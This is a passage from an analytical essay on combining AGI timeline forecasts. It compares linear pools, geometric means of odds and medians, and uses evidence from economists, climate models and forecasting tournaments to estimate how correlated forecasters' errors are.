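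For a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2040, a logarithmic pool with W = 1 averages the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Forecasters often apply this rule year by year and join the results into a curve. The rule passes the duplication test, since two forecasters who both say 80% get a pooled probability of 80%, whereas multiplying their odds from an even prior would give 94%.

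The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the result falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary average barely moves, from 5.5% to 5.05%. If one source gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero. This would matter for the lab leaders' forecasts. If someone turned Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" into a narrow distribution and put it in a logarithmic pool, it could nearly eliminate the later dates that the other sources take seriously.

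### Mixing the distributions

A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the sources' probabilities. To find its variance, imagine picking one source at random, with the weights as the chances, and then drawing an arrival date from that source's distribution. The date varies because each source is uncertain, and also because the sources have different centres. These two contributions add:

variance of the linear pool = average variance within sources + variance between source centres

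Nothing here divides by n. A hundred sources with identical distributions give the same linear pool as one of them.

Suppose source A has a median of 5 years and source B a median of 20. On a log scale measured in doublings, B's median is two doublings later than A's. Let each source have a standard deviation of one doubling, so that A's 80% interval runs from about 2 to 12 years and B's from about 8 to 49. The average variance within sources is 1. Each median is one doubling from their midpoint, 10 years, so the variance between medians is also 1, and the linear pool has a variance of 2. The independent pool has the same centre but a variance of 0.5, a quarter as large.

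The right width for the pooled forecast depends on what the sources are. A linear pool makes sense for rival theories when one of them is correct and nobody knows which, since each weight can then represent the chance that its theory is correct. It makes less sense for noisy estimates of the same quantity, because averaging them cancels some of the noise and a linear pool does not narrow to reflect that.

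To see how large the discrepancy can be, take four equally weighted sources whose published variance of 1 correctly describes their errors. The linear pool's centre is their plain average, so the variance of its error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/4. The expected variance between centres is (1 − ρ) × 3/4. (The factor of 3/4 appears because the pool measures each centre's distance from the average of these four sources, which one extreme source pulls towards itself.)

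| Error correlation ρ | True error variance of the average | Variance of the independent pool | Expected variance of the linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The independent pool is right only at ρ = 0 and the linear pool only at ρ = 1. In between, the linear pool is too wide. It also narrows as correlation rises, because sources that share more of their error lie closer together, but it should widen because its centre becomes less reliable.

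Even so, in this model a linear pool doesn't understate the uncertainty, on average, as long as the sources judge their own uncertainty correctly. If they are all overconfident and agree, the pool will be equally overconfident.

### Averaging percentiles and taking medians

Another method averages the sources' 10th percentiles, medians and 90th percentiles separately. The width of the pooled 80% interval equals the average width of the sources' intervals, since the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. The interval therefore doesn't widen because sources disagree or narrow because there are more of them. For sources A and B, averaging on the log scale gives a median of 10 years and an 80% interval from about 4 to 24 years. When the sources are bell curves of equal width, as here, the result is the same as a logarithmic pool with W = 1.

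Averaging the percentiles in years works badly because a few enormous answers dominate. Some respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could automate every occupation. In Adamczewski's tables, their median answer was 70 years and their mean was about 784,000.

The median is much less sensitive to such answers. Adamczewski found that taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability. The median also gives a more concentrated distribution than averaging the probabilities. For example, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted a two-parameter curve to each of 289 respondents' forecasts and took the median of each parameter. The resulting curve was steeper than the average of the respondents' probabilities,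 although both methods put the 50% point at nearly the same year. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the steepness to the type of curve, which assumes that human-level AI will certainly arrive eventually.

The curve is steeper mainly because the median gives little influence to people with extreme views. The steepness doesn't imply that anyone assumed independence, since the number of respondents doesn't affect these medians. Entering all 289 people twice would leave the curve unchanged. Whether people with extreme views should have so little influence depends on whether they are careless or have noticed something the others missed.

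### Duplicated sources

Entering every source twice is a useful test, but it is unlikely to happen by accident. More often, a pool includes one view several times and the others once. Suppose two newsletters republish source A's forecast under their own names, and someone pools all three versions with source B's forecast.

| Method | Centre and variance, A and B once each | Centre and variance, A three times and B once |
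|---|---|---|
| Independent pool | 10 years, 0.5 | 7 years, 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool with W = 1, or averaged percentiles | 10 years, 1 | 7 years, 1 |
| Linear pool | 10 years, 2 | 7 years, 1.75 |

The centres are averages on the log scale, and all of them move from 10 years towards A's 5. The independent pool's variance also halves, so its forecast becomes more precise as it becomes more biased. The linear pool narrows only slightly, because A's view now dominates, which reduces the average disagreement. Its variance can't fall below 1, the variance of a single source, however many copies of A there are.

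The shift in the linear pool's centre is still serious. The chance that AGI arrives within five years rises from 26% to 38%, even though nobody has learned anything new. A linear pool keeps duplicates from distorting the forecast's width, but not its centre. If the newsletters had republished B instead, the same error would have pushed the forecast later.

Anyone who recognises the copies can restore the original pool exactly by dividing A's original share of the weight among the three versions. Partial copies are harder to correct for. A forecaster who read A's report, believed half of it and added some evidence of her own should get more than a third of A's share but less than a full share, and there is no obvious way to decide how much.

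Medians have the same weakness. In 2026, the forecasting team Sentinel reported when its members expected AI to be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown. The five members' medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the group median was 2031. Two more members repeating the 2050 view would have moved the group median to 2038.

### A precise survey median is not a precise arrival date

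A different mistake with large surveys is to treat a precise estimate of the respondents' average opinion as a precise forecast of AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the AI Impacts series, drew a 95% band around its aggregate curve by *bootstrapping*. The survey team drew a new sample at random from the original respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the curve. They did this 10,000 times and plotted the middle 95% of the results for each year. A narrow band shows that a different sample of similar researchers would probably have given a similar average.

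The band is much narrower than the actual uncertainty. In the 2023 survey, some respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50, according to Adamczewski's tables. About half of the 1,714 respondents received the question in this form. If their answers roughly fit a bell curve on the log scale, the standard error of the median is a little under one year, and a 95% band runs from about 18 to 22 years. This doesn't show that AGI will probably arrive in that four-year window, because most respondents' own medians fall outside it and each respondent was uncertain too.

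In the notation of the previous section, the error variance of an average of n respondents is c² + u²/n. Bootstrapping estimates only the second term. It draws every new sample from the same people, so an error they all share appears in all 10,000 samples and doesn't widen the band. Reading the band as uncertainty about the arrival date therefore assumes that c², and hence ρ, is zero. With 1,714 respondents, u²/n is small, so the band will almost always be narrow.

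Survey results give direct evidence of errors that the band doesn't capture. Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate 50% point was 34 years away for respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 for those who named years for fixed probabilities. At least one form of the question must have shifted its whole group's answers, and a larger sample wouldn't have reduced that shift. The combined forecast, which gives both forms equal weight, was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

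The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn in a note to their graph that this reflects the larger sample, not convergence among respondents. Adamczewski thinks they have always interpreted the band correctly but that casual readers may not have. In his own graph, he replaced it with a region that contains the middle half of the individual forecasts. He says a region containing 95% of them would cover almost the entire plot.

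### How published summaries combine their sources

The AI Impacts aggregate is a linear pool. For each year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of the probabilities on the respondents' fitted curves. On Adamczewski's reading of the 2023 curve, the probability of high-level machine intelligence reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. The range is very wide, as one would expect from a linear pool of people who disagree so much. Adamczewski would have considered the geometric mean of odds, but at nearly every year, many fitted curves were so close to 0% or 100% that the pooled probability would have been exactly 0% or 100%.

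Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, divided the forecasts in its 2023 review of AI timelines, now mainly of historical interest, into explicit models and overall judgments. Its staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and the weights within each group added up to one.

Epoch combined the five models with a linear pool. It argued that the models start from different assumptions, so the chance of AGI by a given year is the sum, over the models, of the chance that a model's assumptions hold multiplied by the chance of AGI by that year if they do. Strictly, this requires exactly one of the models to be right, which is doubtful for any list of models. The pool's median was 2089, and its 90th percentile was the year 3022. Its 10th percentile was 2032, although four of the five models had 10th percentiles of 2042 or later. The fifth, Ajeya Cotra's "biological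 anchors" model, which estimates the computing power needed for AGI by comparison with brains and evolution, had a 10th percentile of 2031 and half of the weight. In a linear pool, one source with substantial weight is enough to give early dates a noticeable probability.

Epoch pooled the five judgments with a weighted geometric mean of odds, because it regarded them as experts' all-things-considered views rather than rival sets of assumptions. The pooled median was 2045, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2107. That interval is almost the same as the one from Samotsvety, the forecasting group with the largest weight, which ran from 2024 to 2104. If Epoch had treated the judgments as five equally precise independent sources, the pooled interval would have been less than half as wide as a single source's on the log scale.

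Samotsvety's entry in Epoch's review was also a pool. Atkinson, who added it, fitted curves to the individual members' forecasts and combined them by the geometric mean of odds. The results were close to Samotsvety's own aggregate, so the choice of method made little difference there. For the models, however, Epoch warned that the combined timeline depended heavily on the method of aggregation, even more than on the weights.

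The list of judgments also contained partial duplicates. One of the five was Cotra's personal forecast, which she made by updating the inputs to her biological anchors model. Another came from Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the review. Under Epoch's method, this overlap could not narrow the interval as it would have under multiplication, but it could still have moved the centre.

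Other summaries report only a central estimate. Sentinel's median of medians leaves out how uncertain its members were. The earliest 10th percentile among them was October 2027, and the latest 90th percentile was "never". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports a median for its public survey, which was 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a group median for its panel too. 80,000 Hours compares five groups side by side without calculating a pooled distribution. Its author puts "some weight on all the groups" and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, although many experts think it will take much longer.

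One informal suggestion is to mix the distributions that Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. This would be another linear pool. It would be wide, because each distribution is wide and their medians are far apart.

| Summary | What it combines | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 1,714 researchers | Mean of probabilities | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
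| Epoch AI, 2023 | Five models | Weighted mean of probabilities | Median 2089, 80% interval 2032 to 3022 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Five judgments | Weighted geometric mean of odds | Median 2045, 80% interval 2025 to 2107 |
| Sentinel, 2026 | Five forecasters | Median of medians | 2031, no pooled interval |
| AI Futures Project | Survey participants | Median of medians | 2030, no pooled interval |
| 80,000 Hours | Five groups | Informal judgment | No pooled distribution |

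None of these summaries multiplies the sources' densities, and none would become narrower if every source appeared in it twice.

### Does the problem matter if nobody multiplies?

A reader might object that the independent pool is a straw man. If the published summaries use averages and medians, warning people about multiplying densities seems pointless.

The objection is right about the published curves. Where they are too narrow, the cause must be something other than an assumption of independence, such as overconfident sources. Judged by the effective number of sources, a linear pool is probably too wide, and replacing it with a dependence-aware pool would usually narrow the interval. The need to count dependence is therefore not an argument against these summaries.

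Most people form their view of AGI from several sources, one at a time. They might read about a survey, later see a platform's forecast, and then hear an interview with a lab leader, adjusting their opinion each time. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor that reflects how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A reader who works out each factor as though she hadn't seen the other sources ends up with the same odds as a pool that treats the sources as independent.

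Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance of AGI by some date, or odds of 3 to 7. She then reads four sources, each of which would double her odds on its own. If she doubles her odds for each source, she moves to 46%, 63%, 77% and then 87%. If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, Kahn's model implies that the four should count as 1.6 independent sources, which multiplies her odds by about 3 and leaves her at 57%. The first source should still double her odds, but the second should raise them by only about 26%, the third by 12% and the fourth by 7%.

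Each of her steps looks reasonable on its own, and she never writes down a value for ρ, so the mistake is hard to see. Someone who published an independent pool would at least state the method, and a critic could object to it.

Treating convergence as confirmation can count the same evidence more than once. 80,000 Hours reports that every group in its review had shortened its estimates in recent years. If the groups had reacted to separate discoveries, their agreement would be strong evidence that AGI is closer than people had thought. But 80,000 Hours also observes that the success of ChatGPT and other large language models surprised AI researchers as much as everyone else. To the extent that the groups were all reacting to that success, a reader who has already accounted for it learns little more from their shared shift. The success of these models may still be very good evidence for shorter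 timelines.

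## How correlated the errors of AGI forecasters are

There are no past arrivals of AGI from which to calculate ρ, so the natural starting point is forecasts of other things that people have checked against outcomes.

### Correlations measured in other fields

The cleanest estimates of ρ come from economics, where Diebold and colleagues estimated it for growth and inflation forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. For every quarter, they drew 30,000 random groups of each size, averaged the forecasts within each group, and found the ρ that best reproduced how the squared error fell as the groups grew. The table adds the effective number that each estimate implies for the survey's average of 38 participants.

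| Quarters ahead | ρ, growth | 38 economists are worth | ρ, inflation | 38 economists are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.63 | 1.6 |

The standard errors are about 0.03 for growth and 0.07 for inflation, so sampling noise is too small to change the main result. A survey of 38 professionals provides less information than two independent forecasters would.

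Economists' errors are more correlated for growth than for inflation, even though they disagree more about growth. One quarter ahead, a single economist's error variance is 18.6 squared percentage points for growth and 3.7 for inflation. Multiplying each variance by its correlation ρ gives the part that economists share, which is 14.9 for growth and 2.1 for inflation. The rest is specific to each economist, and is 3.7 for growth and 1.5 for inflation. This individual part is more than twice as large for growth as for inflation, but the shared part is seven times as large, probably because recessions surprise everyone at once.

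Much of this shared error is nobody's mistake. An economist who had used all the available evidence perfectly in the autumn of 2019 would still have missed the pandemic, and so would her colleagues. Likewise, a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would delay AGI relative to every forecast made before it, and an unexpected breakthrough would bring it forward. Sources with entirely separate evidence and methods would still share these errors. This is probably the best reason to think that ρ is well above zero, and it should matter more for an event that may be decades away than for next quarter's growth. (The economists' correlations barely rise between one quarter ahead and four, but a year is too short to reveal much about decades.)

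The economists are a poor guide in another respect, because they all forecast the same official statistics, while AGI forecasters use different definitions of AGI. These differences add error specific to each forecaster, which lowers the correlation ρ.

Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts in several other fields: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Their lowest figure, 0.60, comes from the *Time* magazine study, whose thirteen forecasters all worked from the same five facts. These are all correlations between judgments, so they can't be used as values of ρ, the correlation between errors, and they don't even set a limit on it.

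The correlation between experts' judgments doesn't determine the correlation between their errors. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance P, and a surprise, with variance S. Each expert reports the predictable part plus independent noise with variance 1. Because the judgments share the predictable part, their correlation is P/(P + 1). The errors share the surprise, so their correlation is S/(S + 1). If P = 9 and S = 0, the judgments correlate at 0.9 and the errors at zero. If P = 1 and S = 9, the judgments correlate at 0.5 and the errors at 0.9. Sports results and AGI could easily lie at opposite ends of this range. The published figures therefore show that experts make similar judgments, but they don't establish ρ, the correlation between AGI forecasters' errors.

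Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, measured how correlated the errors of 24 climate models were. They compared the models' output with observations from 1979 to 1999. For each of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, they mapped where each model was wrong and by how much, then correlated the maps. The 24 models were equivalent to three or four independent ones.

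Their effective number follows a different formula from the one for averages. They derive it from the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise correlations, which measure how much of the variation follows each of several unrelated patterns. If every pair has the same correlation, their formula reduces to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

with ρ squared. For 24 models, a result of three to four implies a ρ between 0.47 and 0.55, and an average of the models would then be as precise as about two independent ones. In reality the pairs differ, which makes the average correlation somewhat lower than this.

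Pennell and Reichler also repeated the calculation after removing from each model's error the part that matched the average error of all 24. The effective number of models rose to 7.5 by the same method and to about 9 by another. Nine pairs of models still had clearly similar errors, typically because the same centre had built both or because they shared code. But the most important similarities were common to all the models and could be detected only by comparing the models with observations. Someone who could only compare the models with one another, as is the case for people who compare AGI forecasts, would have arrived at something like the higher number.

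### From single forecasters to whole panels

The economists' correlations describe individuals, while most AGI sources combine many people. Combining removes own error from each source before anyone compares the sources, so panels can have highly correlated errors even when their members don't. If two panels of m people come from the same population, and any two people's errors correlate at ρ, the panels' average errors have a correlation of

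ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Splitting the 38 economists at random into two panels of 19 would give two averages whose errors correlate at 0.96 for inflation and 0.99 for growth. Even if individuals' errors correlated at only 0.2, the errors of the averages from two panels of 40 would correlate at 0.91.

LEAP has hundreds of members and the AI Impacts survey more than a thousand respondents, so the quirks of individual forecasters have little effect on either result. The correlation between the errors of such large sources is below 1 because of differences between the groups, such as who was invited and how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

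*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing, selection and anchoring as weaknesses of expert surveys, and they affect ρ differently. Errors caused by a survey's wording are mostly specific to that survey, because other sources word their questions differently. Selection errors are partly shared, since nearly all the sources rely on people who chose to spend time thinking about AI. Anchoring errors are shared to the extent that people start from the same well-known numbers.

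### Shared misses on AI questions

Some forecasts about AI have already resolved. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they made their forecasts between June and October, and 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred. Three were scores on standard language-model tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

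| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress all four times, although the experts gave one of the outcomes 43.5%, so it hardly counts as a miss. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 0.2% on the experts' probabilities and 0.003% on the superforecasters'. But better language models raised all the scores together. If a single development had decided all four outcomes, the chance could have been as high as each group's lowest probability, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The four outcomes are therefore probably closer to one surprise than to four. One surprise can show that a shared error exists,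 but not how large such errors usually are.

Two climate questions from the same tournament give a rough measure of how much error superforecasters and experts shared. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. On a log scale, the square of the two groups' average error makes up 96% of their mean squared error on hydrogen and 99% on carbon capture. The institute picked these questions because the forecasts had missed badly, so the percentages are certainly higher than for typical questions. Still, the gap between the groups was small compared with their errors.

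The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters on all six questions. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate. The groups therefore seem to have a stable difference in outlook, which would count as error specific to each group, and a larger error that they share. Some of the shared error may come from the tournament's format, which encouraged participants to persuade one another.

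The institute has seen similar misses since. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so AI had improved less than the scores suggest.

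In spring 2026, LEAP asked about *time horizons*, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three median forecasts now look likely to be too low.

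These near-term forecasts were almost identical, but the groups disagreed about when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All panelists had the same recent value, 1.5 hours, as a starting point for the short forecast, but they had to rely more on their own views for the longer one. AGI forecasts are longer-range still, which suggests that the near-identical errors on short questions overstate ρ for AGI.

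An AI can also score well on tests and still be some way short of AGI, so forecasters who underestimated the scores may have been right to doubt that high scores would soon lead to machines that can do most jobs. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. This evidence covers experts and superforecasters but not lab leaders, who expect AGI far sooner. If the first two groups' forecasts turn out too late and the lab leaders' too early, their errors will have opposite signs.

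The tournament also provides direct evidence against a ρ close to 1. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation of the accuracy scores. That couldn't have happened if everyone had made the same errors. The figure doesn't convert into a value of ρ, because it covers all 38 questions and is measured relative to the spread of accuracy scores.

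The tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists will be a more relevant test when it resolves in 2030. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### What the sources have in common

The most obvious link between sources would be shared respondents. As Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most earlier surveys of AI experts recruited authors from the proceedings of leading conferences, so they repeatedly sampled the same population. Zhang and colleagues matched some respondents to their 2019 survey with the answers those people had given AI Impacts in 2016.

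LEAP draws partly on the same population as the AI Impacts survey, but probably few people answered both. Of the 719 computer scientists LEAP invited, 61 took part. If all 61 had also received the latest AI Impacts survey and answered at its overall rate of about 10%, about six people would be in both. The overlap could be higher, because people who answer one survey are more likely to answer another, but even 61 people would be a small share of the AI Impacts sample. LEAP also includes industry professionals from companies like those whose leaders make up another source, yet its median expert expects much slower progress than those leaders do.

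Shared evidence, such as METR's time horizons, is a more serious link. LEAP members saw recent time horizons when forecasting future ones, and Daniel Kokotajlo's group built its original model of AI progress on the same measurements. In 2025 METR also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. If time horizons are a misleading guide to how close AGI is, all the forecasts that rely on them will be wrong in the same direction.

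A simple model shows how shared evidence turns into correlation. Suppose that each source gives a weight w to evidence that all of them use, and 1 − w to evidence that it alone has. Suppose also that each body of evidence is equally unreliable and that their errors are independent. Then

ρ = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Giving a third of the weight to common evidence produces a ρ of 0.2. Half produces 0.5, and two thirds produces 0.8.

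Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they use different evidence. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each judge forms a weighted average of several cues and adds some random error, and the correlation between judges depends most on the correlation between the cues. If two judges each use a different single cue, their judgments correlate as strongly as the cues do, apart from the effect of random error. The same algebra applies to errors. One AGI forecaster might extrapolate the growth of computing power and another the revenue of AI companies. If both trends make AGI look closer than it is, both forecasts will err in the same direction.

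People also adopt each other's conclusions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 essay on an effective altruism forum, suggested that nearly everything its readers believed about when AGI will arrive might come from about ten people. If so, readers who treated each other's estimates as independent would be far too confident.

A commenter on the essay recalled more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that they knew smart people who thought so. He traced their views back to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, so their opinions amounted to one independent source. The prediction came true about a year later.

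The essay promoted a survey that 91 forum users answered in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) presents the results. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most. "Myself" and Ajeya Cotra were the most common answers, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common. The analysts also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their assumptions were so similar.

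This survey is thin evidence about today's sources. Anyone could respond, and few respondents are likely to belong to the panels that matter here. It is also unclear how much weight respondents gave to the names they listed. Surprisingly few named Metaculus or the AI Impacts surveys, so the results are weak evidence that people copy those sources. They do show that a few people's reasoning had spread widely in one influential community. Some respondents who answered "myself" may also have been deferring to others, because people who adopt an expert's arguments often trust those arguments mainly because of who made them.

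When forecasters talk to each other, their errors can become correlated, depending on who talks to whom. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2026) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts, replace their own with the average of what they have seen, and then report to a decision-maker who averages the reports.

If four experts make forecasts with independent errors of variance 1, the average of their forecasts has a variance of 0.25. But suppose one expert is famous, so she sees all four forecasts while the others each see only their own and hers. If each expert then reports the average of the forecasts they have seen, her original forecast gets 44% of the weight in the final average instead of 25%, and the variance of that average rises to 0.30. Dividing the average covariance of the reported errors by their average variance gives a correlation of 0.57. A decision-maker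 who knew how accurate each report was but assumed the reports were independent would calculate a variance of 0.11 for the final average.

Suppose instead that the four sit in a circle and each averages his own forecast with his two neighbours'. The correlation between the reported errors is even higher, 0.67, but the final average is as good as if they had never spoken, because everyone's forecast still counts equally. The effective number falls from 4 to 1.33 only because each expert's forecast has become three times as precise. Fernandes proves that networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts, such as circles, lose the least information, and that among sparsely connected networks, star-shaped ones lose the most.

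The deference survey suggests something closer to a star network, in which forecasters are connected through a central hub. LEAP's organisers, by contrast, report everyone's results back to the panel, so members can compare their forecasts with the whole group's. In either case, the conversation has already made each report more precise, so treating the reports as independent would count that benefit twice.

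### Forecasts that move together

AGI forecasts often move in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters it tracked moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Metaculus, Dario Amodei, Kokotajlo and several others moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. In the first months of 2026, everyone who updated moved their dates earlier. These shared movements don't prove that ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, is high.

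We would expect the forecasts of any group that reads the news to move together, even if the forecasters' errors are independent. If a new AI system does far better than expected, every sensible forecaster should move to an earlier date. This removes an error they had in common if they move by the right amount, but adds one if they all overreact.

A better sign of shared error is whether people could have predicted how the forecasts would move. As FutureSearch observes, a forecaster who uses all her evidence properly shouldn't know which way her forecast will move next. Regular reversals suggest that forecasters overreact, while a long run of moves in the same direction suggests that they reacted too slowly. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 are too few to establish a pattern. The AI Impacts surveys look more like a long run, since each round's median has been earlier than the last. The early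 respondents probably shared the error of forecasting dates that were too late, although the samples changed between rounds and the latest median could be too early.

In LEAP, the average forecasts of experts and superforecasters moved together even though many individual forecasts did not. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the same panelists to rate, from 1 to 10, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. But of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% changed their rating by no more than a point, while 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that.

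### Why disagreement doesn't show independence

The wide disagreement among AGI forecasters suggests that they aren't all copying each other or relying on the same evidence. It shows that their own errors are large, and for a given amount of shared error, larger own errors mean a lower ρ. But disagreement doesn't show how large the shared error is, because that error cancels out of every comparison between sources. The economists disagreed more about growth than about inflation, yet their errors were more correlated for growth.

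Murphy and colleagues found that, across LEAP's questions, disagreement between forecasters made up 51% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and their stated uncertainty made up the other 49%. Disagreement estimates the own-error variance, u². If forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, the uncertainty they state should equal their total error variance, c² + u². Disagreement should then be smaller than stated uncertainty, and equal to it only if there is no shared error. The near-even split therefore shouldn't be read as a ρ of about one half.

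LEAP's experts disagree slightly more than this allows. Taken at face value, their intervals imply no shared error, but it is more likely that the intervals are too narrow. If ρ is 0.5, the experts' true error variance is twice their disagreement, and their intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. If ρ is 0.8, they should be 2.3 times as wide. The misses on AI benchmarks make some overconfidence plausible. However, the 51% is an average over many kinds of question, and some of the disagreement may come from people interpreting a question differently.

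For AGI itself, take four sources whose medians are 2, 6, 16 and 21 years away. These are illustrative, but they resemble the spread from lab leaders through Metaculus and AI Impacts to LEAP. Their natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.79, 2.77 and 3.04, with a mean of 2.08, which corresponds to 8 years. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 1.07, so a typical source differs from the consensus by a factor of 2.9. (Using 4 years instead of 6 for the second source, which is nearer to Metaculus's latest median, raises the standard deviation only to 1.12.)

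Squaring 1.07 gives an estimate of 1.14 for u². Calculating ρ from this also requires an assumption about how wrong the consensus might be. The table instead lists the shared error that each value of ρ would require.

| ρ | Typical shared error | Range that this puts around 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 8 years exactly |
| 0.2 | A factor of 1.7 | 5 to 14 years |
| 0.5 | A factor of 2.9 | 3 to 23 years |
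| 0.8 | A factor of 8.5 | 1 to 67 years |

The ranges cover one standard deviation of shared error on either side, or about a two-thirds chance if the errors follow a bell curve. Nobody should believe that ρ = 0, because the only uncertainty left would then come from each source's own errors, and with enough sources one could predict the year of AGI's arrival as exactly as one liked. At ρ = 0.8, the two-thirds range runs from 1 to 67 years, which is wider than the 80% intervals of Kokotajlo, Metaculus or the LEAP experts. If ρ were that high and sources disagreed this much, all of those forecasts would be much too confident.

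But the disagreement is probably inflated, because the four sources define AGI differently. Suppose definitions account for half of the variance, so that u² is really 0.57. A shared variance of 1.14 is as plausible as before, but it now gives a ρ of 0.67 instead of 0.5. A ρ of 0.8 would now require a typical shared error of a factor of only 4.5, or a range from 2 to 36 years, which is easier to accept. If the sources all answered the same question, they would therefore agree more closely, and their errors would be more correlated.

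Four medians are also a very small sample. If they came from a bell curve, its true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 4, even before considering differences in how AGI is defined.

### Low, middle and high values

The calculations below use ρ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These values are judgments informed by the evidence above, not estimates from a dataset of AGI forecasts.

The middle value is the same as for climate models and slightly lower than for economists' inflation forecasts. It corresponds to sources giving about half their weight to shared evidence. Given how much the sources disagree, it means their consensus could easily be wrong by a factor of three. That seems reasonable for a technology that nobody has built, or that only a minority thinks exists.

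A value of 0.2 suits someone who thinks the sources differ in important ways. The lab leaders see unreleased systems, LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers, and Metaculus forecasters answer a question whose criteria include robotics. That person would also need some confidence that no single event could delay or hasten AGI by much more than a factor of two relative to all the forecasts. This assumption is demanding, so 0.2 is better as a lower limit than as a central estimate.

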